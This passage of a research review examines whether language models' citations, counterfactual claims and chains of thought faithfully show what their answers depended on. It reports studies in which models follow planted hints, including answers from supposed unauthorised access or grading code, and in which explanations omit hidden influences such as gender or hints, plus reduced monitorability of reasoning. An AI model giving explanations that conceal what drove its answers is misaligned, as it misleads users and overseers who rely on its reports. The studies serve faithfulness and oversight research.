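van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces a citation. Their method, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts and copies some of its internal values from one run into the other. One prompt contains a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other an irrelevant one. The question is the same in both. They then measure whether the model becomes more or less likely to start a citation after its answer.

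Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in the two prompts. This suggests that the model checks whether the document and the question mention the same name. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, though one would expect them to be if the citation depended on the model having found its answer in the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. The Batman cartoon also shared names with the question about the Joker, although that case involved a different model.

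The evidence comes from one model, and the patching used short questions with a single sentence pattern. The method identifies which parts of the model matter, but not how they connect. Those parts do affect citations, since amplifying them by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of the missing citations in one test. But this also made the model cite irrelevant documents slightly more often, so it seems to alter the general tendency to cite.

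### ProvenAI: cited and influential sources

Faizan and Alharthi (2026) argue in *ProvenAI* that a system should separately measure whether the answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and whether removing a document changes the output. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, with ten retrieved documents for each.

The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its "citation fidelity" was 71.55%. Citation fidelity compares the titles of the cited documents with those the benchmark lists as necessary, and penalises both missing and extra titles. The model must therefore have cited some of the expected articles even for questions it got wrong. The score doesn't measure faithfulness, because it doesn't test whether an article supports a particular sentence or influenced it.

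To measure influence, ProvenAI removes one document, generates a new answer and computes a score between 0 and 1:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

This takes about 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi left it out of the full evaluation. They show how cited and influential sources can differ with one question, which asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two expected articles. ProvenAI labelled only one of those articles as influential, along with seven documents the model didn't cite.

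The example shows that a model's citations can be perfect while its output is sensitive to many uncited documents, but not that those seven documents contributed to the "yes". ProvenAI calls a document influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so about half of the documents normally qualify, however large or small their effects are. Here the ten scores averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest can't be far below 0.7, and removing the supposedly weak source must also have changed much of the output. The score counts changed words, so the model may have answered "yes" every time in different words. A control that removes an unrelated passage would show how much the wording changes whenever someone edits the prompt. The example also covers only one question, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

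### Training a model to cite what it used

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the removal test into a reward. For each statement, SelfCite compares how probable the statement is when the prompt contains only the cited sentences with how probable it is when the prompt contains everything else:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | all sentences except the cited ones)

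The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough for the statement and the rest of the text is not. For example, suppose the question includes the customs rule, and the statement is that customs will clear the cargo on the day it arrives. The model gives this statement a probability of 0.9 if the text contains the certificate (F4) or the express desk (F5), and 0.3 if it contains neither.

| Cited | Calculation | Reward |
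|---|---|---|
| F4 | log 0.9 − log 0.9 | 0 |
| F4 and F5 | log 0.9 − log 0.3 | 1.1 |
| F1 | log 0.3 − log 0.9 | −1.1 |

The reward therefore favours citing both alternatives, whereas leave-one-out would score each 0. Citing both is useful to a reader who wants to know what would overturn the claim, even if the model relied on only one.

Chuang and colleagues applied the reward to LongCite-8B, a model that already cites individual sentences in long documents. One version generates ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Another trains the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer such citations to its original ones. They measured the results on the benchmark LongBench-Cite:

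| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

The reward measures how much cited sentences influence the answer, but the benchmark's F1 score reflects GPT-4o's judgement of whether those sentences fully support the statement and whether each is relevant. The gains therefore show that sentences which influence an answer also tend to support it, but not that the trained model's citations are more faithful.

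Like other removal tests, the reward provides little information when the model already knows the fact. Abbas and colleagues tried using its two parts, necessity and sufficiency, to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67 across six models.

Training on the reward can also teach a model to cite more text instead of choosing it better. The preferred citations were slightly longer than the originals, and without a correction the model's average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, while its F1 on the HotpotQA questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by padding the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, which raised F1 to 71.5.

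Later methods reward related properties. *REFACT* (2026) checks whether the question can be answered from the cited content, which resembles SelfCite's test of sufficiency. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did best on average when training combined this reward with one for tracing citations to their source. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite cells in tables. Without its faithfulness reward, the faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers stayed about as accurate. The model still cited real cells in the right format, but almost at random. Like the results for the search agents, this suggests that a model can answer well without citing well. Rewarding citations doesn't necessarily improve answers, either. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains an agent to write research reports, adding a citation reward changed the average score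 on four benchmarks from 61.2 to 60.6.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their experiment to train models. They would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moves, but they haven't tried this. In their experiments the planted words always came at the end of a passage, so unless training varied the position, a model might just learn to ignore the ends of passages.

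## Can a trace correctly say what would change if a fact were flipped?

Citations identify a passage, but they don't show what the model would have answered if the passage had contained a different fact. A trace can include this in a line such as "If the crossing took 12 days, the answer would be 'late'." A reader could take this line as the model's prediction of its own answer, the answer the model gave when someone changed the crossing time and reran it, or the correct answer for a 12-day crossing.

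The right answer is "late", but the model's prediction and its answer on a rerun can each differ from that:

| Model's prediction | Answer when rerun | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | The model answers correctly and predicts that it will |
| Late | In time | The model answers wrongly and doesn't predict it |
| In time | In time | The model answers wrongly but predicts it |
| In time | Late | The model answers correctly but predicts it won't |

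The model that answers from habit is in the second row. In the third row, the trace is faithful, although the model is bad at the task.

Comparing the prediction with the rerun tests the trace's faithfulness, and comparing the rerun with the right answer tests the model's accuracy. Comparing the prediction with the right answer tests neither, because anyone who can add up the dates could make the same prediction without using the model. A trace should therefore label each "what if" line as either a rerun or only a prediction.

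### Constructing a flip

An investigator can rerun the model with a 12-day crossing, the smallest whole number of days that should change the verdict, to test whether the model's answer changes at the right point. An 11-day crossing tests whether it changes too early. A 40-day crossing would be a poor choice because the model may reject an implausible value, as Abbas and colleagues found with dates moved by more than a century.

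The investigator then has to change every mention of the old value. If the carrier's brochure still gives 10 days, the prompt contains two conflicting values, and the result shows which source the model relies on.

Other facts may depend on the one that changed. Suppose the prompt also contains a note that the ship arrives on 13 March. Changing the note to 15 March shows what the model would answer if the crossing took 12 days. Leaving the note unchanged makes the prompt inconsistent, but shows whether the model relies on the crossing time or on the note. The departure date and the deadline should stay the same, since neither depends on the crossing time.

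Finally, the investigator has to run both versions several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating a single run as definitive for this reason. The effect of the flip is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = p("in time" | 10 days) − p("in time" | 12 days)

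If the model answers "in time" in 27 of 30 runs with the original prompt and in 6 of 30 with the changed one, the estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Small differences mean little with so few runs. If the true probability were one half in both versions, the difference between two batches of 30 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.13. With more than two possible answers, one can measure the effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities.

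### Comparing claimed with actual influence

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses flips to check which parts of a question a model's explanations leave out. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses the better candidate for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man and Candidate B is a 26-year-old woman, and both have suitable skills and traits. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the team swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose B 30% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills, traits and age, but never gender.

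The full method works on concepts, such as the candidates' ages, instead of single words:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, their current values and plausible alternatives. It also puts each concept in a category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, keeping the rest the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
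4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as having influenced the answer.
5. A statistical model estimates each concept's actual effect and compares it with how often the explanations mention the concept.

Matton and colleagues measure the actual effect with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answer probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart:

effect = sum over all answers y of p′(y) × log(p′(y) / p(y))

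Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) is its probability after the change. For the nurses, the percentages above give 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them.

Fifty answers per version still leave a noisy estimate, so the team uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pools information across questions in the same dataset. The model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. If identity concepts strongly affect many answers, the estimate for an identity concept with unclear data moves towards a strong effect. The direction can still vary, so gender may shift the answer towards Candidate A in one question and Candidate B in another.

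The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' actual effects and how often the explanations mention them. It is 1 if the two rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if explanations tend to mention concepts with smaller effects more often. A second hierarchical model estimates this correlation for each question and for the whole dataset. The table shows scores for 30 social bias questions and 30 medical exam questions, with 90% credible intervals, which are ranges that have a 90% probability of containing the true score according to the model.

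| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The individual questions are more informative. In one social bias question, a rich man and a low-income man are at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the models are asked which man is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the described actions were ambiguous.

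When the team removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were as ambiguous as before. The mention of wealth had apparently contributed to their refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues regard this as a hidden effect of safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements about social groups. When the team swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help if he was rich, and its explanations didn't mention this either. A trace that included only the removal or only the swap would omit part of the dependence.

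For the medical questions, the team only removed concepts, because it is hard to know how much a small change in a clinical value should matter. One question is about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

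The method depends on GPT-4o making clean edits, and Matton and colleagues found some errors. It also changes one concept at a time, so it can miss the influence of correlated concepts. A more basic limit for a provenance trace is that the score depends on whether an explanation mentions a concept, not on any claim about what would happen if the concept changed. A model whose explanations always cite the crossing time could score well even if they gave the wrong number of days at which the answer changes.

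### Finding a change that alters the output

A reader with no particular flip in mind may want to know what would have to change for the answer to be different. In credit scoring, an applicant might learn from such a counterfactual explanation that a loan $16,000 smaller would have been approved. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea to language models.

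Unlike a credit model, which returns a decision, a language model can return a whole document, worded differently each time. Goethals and colleagues add a classifier that checks the output for one property, such as toxicity or political leaning, and search for parts of the prompt that affect how likely that property is. These parts can be words, sentences or entire documents. For the shipping agent, the classifier could check whether a long reply tells the customer that delivery will be in time. The search would then ignore wording changes that don't alter the verdict.

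The team mainly replaces parts of the prompt with underscores, to signal to the model that something is missing. The framework also allows other replacements, such as synonyms. An explanation based on underscores could show that the verdict depends on the crossing time, but only a search over other values would show that adding two days changes the verdict.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use many small edits to build a graph of how a model classifies texts in general. In one of their tasks, the model reads a patient's description and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza:

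1. The model classifies the texts and proposes concepts that distinguish its classes, such as sensitivity to light.
2. It notes which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites a text so that one concept supports a given diagnosis more or less than before. It then rewrites the result, and so on for 11 rounds, which produces a chain of texts.
4. A program accepts a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. Otherwise the model tries again with feedback, up to five times.
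5. An algorithm for causal discovery, which infers cause and effect from patterns in data, connects the concepts to one another and to the diagnosis.

The rule in step 4 is a useful test for any flip, but it covers only concepts on the list. In the paper's example, the model has to weaken the evidence for migraine in "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", and a possible result is "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The new sentence also adds when the headache began, and the program can't detect that change if the list doesn't include onset.

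Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph to compare theirs with, so they test how well the concepts directly connected to the answer predict it. Across three models and three tasks, these concepts predicted the answer 2 to 8 percentage points more accurately than other sets of concepts did on average. For the diagnoses, accuracy was only 63% to 67%, compared with 33% expected by chance. A graph like this can summarise a model's tendencies, but it is too imprecise to show whether one patient's diagnosis would change. The same model also proposes the concepts, labels them and writes the new texts, so its mistakes can affect every step.

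### Do explanations help someone predict the model?

If a trace correctly shows what an answer depends on, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to changed prompts. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. It tests whether a "what if" line is accurate without requiring knowledge of the model's internal process.

Earlier checks gave mixed results. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) compared several kinds of explanation with the models' behaviour and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the strongest case that such explanations are useful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them.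 Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

The team took the similar cases from real datasets and allowed them to differ in up to two features. They object to artificial edits partly because these can produce impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting patients were medically inconsistent. Real cases avoid this, but if two cases differ in both age and blood pressure, the result doesn't show which difference changed the answer.

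Their score, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, all 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

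In about 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

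*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage test but keeps the facts fixed and changes the question. A good result would show that an explanation helps with other questions about the cargo, but not that it helps predict the effect of a longer crossing.

### CHIVE: experiments on ordinary conversations

Yes-or-no judgements about a few listed features are unusually easy to vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe CHIVE, a system that constructs flips for behaviour found mostly in real conversations with users. It works in four stages:

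1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
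4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, it wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

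CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. They also exclude edits that changed several things at once, behaviour without a clear cause, and results that didn't recur when another agent made the same edit independently. The last check removed about a tenth of the claims, so even a large measured effect can depend on how the edit is worded.

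The team first tested whether tools that read a model's internal values help another model judge these claims. Without any tool, Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, and scored an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the probability of rating a random true claim above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. With each of three tools, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool, which describes internal values in ordinary language, stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

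A trace has the same defect if it lists the parameter names and the wrong range without explicitly linking them, because a reader has to guess whether one led to the other. The three tools could only read internal values, so the result doesn't apply to methods that change those values and observe the effect.

### Can a model predict its own changed answer?

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models directly about their own behaviour. In one test, a user asked whether a post's author had behaved badly and added an opinion, and the model agreed with the user. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no", so neither could tell verdicts that depended on the user's opinion from those that didn't.

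The team trained both models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's results about their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B then answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered "yes" in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict. Both models improved substantially on new claims from CHIVE, including claims from a different source of conversations. Their final AUROC on these claims was within 0.03 of what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved from the conversation alone.

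When the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the other model predicted its behaviour just as well, so the result doesn't mean that the models learned to inspect themselves. A different model could therefore write a trace's "what if" lines about as well as the model that made the claim, if it had enough records of past reruns. Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about self-knowledge, but they compared written explanations without training the models, so both results may be right.

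Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with specific, confident "what if" statements that were often wrong. A precise statement in a trace may therefore be worse than none if nobody has tested it.

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a trained model's explanations with both its own behaviour and the original model's. It reports that the explanations follow changes in the trained model's behaviour, even though the training examples described the original model.

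In CHIVE's tests, anyone who could run the model could have made the edit and seen the result. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the tests as practice for cases where no clean edit exists. For the cargo, rerunning the model shows what would change, so a prediction is mainly useful to a reader who can't run the model or wants to consider more flips than are practical to test. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1.90 each, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

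### How good are models' "what if" answers?

A trace might instead use the model to work out what would really follow from a changed fact. For the cargo, a short program can do this without error. For more open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread, there is no formula, and several answers can be reasonable.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, built WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 "what if" questions about science, technology, history and society. Each answer's score is the average of two parts. The first part turns the answer into a graph of causes and effects and checks whether the answer's text explicitly supports each causal link. The second part uses criteria written for the question to judge whether the answer respects the "what if" premise, covers the important mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty.

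| Model | Causal links | Question criteria | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Some weak answers also drifted from the premise, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the others'. In the cargo example, a model would do this if it accepted a 12-day crossing but later used the arrival date for a 10-day one.

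GPT-5.4 did all the scoring, which could favour a model from the same family. Its final scores correlated well with human ones (0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans). But they measure how coherent and complete an answer is, and Wang, Du and colleagues caution that the scores don't establish whether its causal claims are true. A high score also wouldn't be evidence that a model can predict its own answers, because none of the questions are about them.

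### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

If an explanation omits something that influenced the answer, one remedy is to correct the explanation. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, change the answer instead. Their "removal wrapper" works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the concepts in the question and marks those that the explanation presents as reasons.
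3. The second model deletes all the other concepts from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this second answer and its explanation.

Suppose the user tells the shipping agent that she hopes the cargo will arrive in time, and the explanation mentions only F1 to F4. The wrapper deletes her remark and the express desk before the model answers again. Her hopes can't influence the new answer, so it doesn't matter that the explanation left them out.

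Luo and colleagues call an explanation complete if it mentions everything that influenced the answer, and sound if everything it mentions influenced the answer. The wrapper guarantees completeness for the listed concepts if the second model makes no mistakes and the new explanation mentions the same concepts as the first. If the new explanation omits the departure date, for example, that date may again be a hidden influence.

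The team tested the wrapper on multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a hint that had changed the model's answer. The table shows an adapted version of Matton and colleagues' correlation, and the NSG as a fraction.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.873 | −0.083 | 0.211 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.924 | −0.190 | 0.125 |

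Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion helped less on both measures. The large rise in the correlation comes partly from the design, since a deleted hint has no effect and the explanation doesn't mention it. On the NSG, which is a more independent test, the new explanations helped another model predict the answers, although the 95% confidence intervals start at 0.

The wrapper requires a second answer from the model and extra work from another model. It can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model correctly answers "late" because of a notice about a port strike, but its explanation doesn't mention the notice. The wrapper deletes the notice, and the model now wrongly answers "in time", with a complete explanation. Luo and colleagues designed the method for influences that often shouldn't matter, such as gender in hiring, but the wrapper deletes everything the explanation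 omits, including relevant facts.

Deleting the express desk has a less obvious drawback. In the shortened prompt, same-day clearance depends entirely on the certificate, so the new trace can correctly present the certificate as necessary. But under the user's original facts, the cargo would be in time without it. To know what would overturn the claim, a reader needs to see which facts the wrapper deleted.

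The wrapper can't correct unsound explanations, such as the trace for the answer the model gave from habit. That trace mentions the dates, so the wrapper leaves them in the prompt, and the model answers "in time" again.

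## Do written reasoning steps show what the answer depended on?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is an obvious source for a provenance trace because it already contains the intermediate conclusions that a log leaves out. For the cargo, a model might write these steps:

- R1: The ship leaves on 3 March and takes 10 days, so it arrives on 13 March.
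- R2: There is a customs certificate, so customs clears the cargo the same day.
- R3: Delivery is therefore on 13 March.
- R4: The deadline is 14 March, so delivery is in time.

### From text to graph

A program turns the written reasoning into a dependency graph by splitting it into steps, asking a language model which facts and earlier steps each one uses, and storing the answers as links.

| Step | Links from |
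|---|---|
| R1 | F1, F2 |
| R2 | F4 |
| R3 | R1, R2 |
| R4 | R3, F3 |

Following the links back from R4 leads to F1, F2, F3 and F4. The express desk (F5) is missing because the model didn't write about it. The graph therefore contains only one of the two derivations in the database polynomial, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the cargo would be late without the certificate.

R2 mentions the certificate but not the desk, which could also be informative. If R2 correctly describes how the model reached its answer, it shows which of the two the model used, and removal tests can't show that.

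Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, extract graphs of this kind to improve a model's reasoning. Their system, CRAFT, has a model solve the same problem five times and discards steps whose wording is unusual among the five solutions. A prompt then asks a language model to turn the steps of each solution into nodes and the logical relations between them into edges, with a confidence score for each edge. CRAFT gives an edge this weight within one solution:

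weight = 0.7 × confidence + 0.3 × word overlap between the two steps

CRAFT merges the five graphs, averages each edge's weight across them (counting 0 where the edge is absent) and deletes edges whose average is below 0.3. If confidence runs from 0 to 1, an edge that occurs in only one solution can't average more than 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it. This is a sensible way to find a sound argument, but it can remove facts that a provenance trace should include. Suppose the model relied on the express desk in the answer the user saw, and on the certificate in the other four. The merged graph would contain only the certificate. CRAFT also writes a new solution from the merged graph, so the final text doesn't describe any of the five runs.

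In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) use a graph to check scientific answers as a model writes them. A language model splits the text into claims. Each claim has to be correct and deducible from the question, established science and the claims before it. When a claim fails, the system generates a new continuation from the claims that passed.

Mo and colleagues point out that if a claim can be deduced from either of two others, as same-day clearance can, it has no unique graph unless one link can join several nodes, as in a hypergraph. Their system uses approximate graphs written by the language model Claude, which don't necessarily show the smallest set of claims that a step needs. Mo and colleagues also assume that a deducible claim remains deducible when someone adds more correct information. This suits physics but not the cargo example, because a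 true notice of a port strike would overturn the conclusion "in time".

The links in both papers are a language model's judgements of support. Neither system reruns the original model to check whether the links also show influence.

An experiment by Ling and colleagues suggests why the quality of written reasoning can't show what the answer depended on. They gave four models the same problems with and without the correct answers, and scored the reasoning on four automatic measures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model's score changed by more than 0.02 on any measure. Reasoning that a model writes to justify a known answer can therefore score about as well as reasoning it needs to find one. The measures may be too coarse to detect the difference, but a reader who judges a trace by how well it reads has the same difficulty.

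### Adding a hint that changes the answer

A direct test is to add an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026), Chen's team recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked again with a hint designed to change the answer. When the answer changed, they counted the chain of thought as faithful if it explicitly included the hint.

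Alon and colleagues applied the design to explanations that a model gives after its answer:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. In a new conversation, it gets the same question with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the team asks, "What were the reasons behind your choice?"
4. A second model judges whether the explanation mentions the hint and relies on it. Its judgements agreed with those of human raters about 93% of the time.

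The four kinds of hint were a personal opinion or endorsement, an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, an answer in metadata, and an answer in what looked like grading code. The table shows how often the explanations disclosed the hint, based on 1,000 changed answers per kind of hint for the two smaller models and 50 for the other two.

| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
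|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 36.1% | 66.3% | 54% | 68% |
| Unauthorised access | 8.6% | 14.1% | 26% | 54% |
| Metadata | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Grading code | 2.8% | 14.4% | 14% | 4% |

A more pointed question, which asked for the "true reason" and any hint from outside the question, raised Llama's rate for unauthorised access to 48.3%. It didn't always help, as GPT-4o's rate for opinions fell from 54% to 42%.

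How often the explanation mentioned an opinion also depended on whose it was. In a separate test with Llama, the explanation credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of cases, a street vendor in 10.7% and a taxi driver in 2.3%. The model followed the taxi driver less often than the professor, but when it did, it almost never mentioned him. A trace built from such explanations would tend to omit the sources readers would most want to question.

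Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with the hint. A model guessing among four options can pick the hinted one by chance, and an explanation that omits the hint would then be accurate. It took 3,378 questions to get 1,000 changed answers from Llama with the grading-code hint, compared with 1,182 for opinions, so chance could account for more of the changes with the grading-code hint, which was weaker. Repeating each question without a hint would show how many answers change by chance.

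All four models are old, and their rates may not apply to current ones. But newer models aren't necessarily easier to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, meaning the text had become less useful for detecting what the model was doing.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to drawing broad conclusions from hint tests. A model's answer comes from a very large number of calculations spread across the network, and any short text must omit most of them. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

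They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention it, whatever the model, dataset or type of hint. They then generated 128 chains of thought per question, kept those that led to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

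Here n is the number of samples that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 with 16 samples, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares marking the right answers. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, because more samples wouldn't help if a model never disclosed the hint.

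The argument is weaker for someone who reads only one answer. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%, but someone who read a single sample would still see no mention 87% of the time. Sampling several chains of thought could be an easy way to look for hidden influences, but it doesn't fix the trace that came with the original answer.

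Leaving out an influence is also a more serious fault in a provenance trace than in an ordinary explanation. If the trace is supposed to list everything that would overturn the claim if it were different, a missing influence makes the list wrong, even if every step it includes is accurate.

### Another output, or part of the cause?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) raises an objection that goes further than omissions. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the program runs the model again to predict a likely text one token at a time, as it would for any other output. It doesn't look up the weights or internal values that produced the earlier output, so the explanation has no special authority over it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

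Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. They mistakenly treated the second output as a check on the first. Sarkar thinks a model's explanations of its answers can still supply arguments for and against an answer and help a user think about it, as long as the interface warns that they don't describe the model's behaviour.

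Sarkar may go too far in concluding that a model's explanations can't reflect the process that produced its answer. A model that explains its answer is usually given the original prompt again and uses the same weights, so it can repeat some of the same calculations. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped others predict a model's answers, which would be surprising if the explanations contained no information about the model. Sarkar also counts citations of web pages as true explanations because they rely on an authority outside the model. But the model chooses which page to cite, and a few planted words can change that choice.

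Unlike E, a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model computes every token of the answer from a text that includes it. The reasoning can therefore be part of what causes the answer. Sarkar discusses prompts that ask for an answer and an explanation together. He accepts that each request can affect the other's output, but holds that the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism.

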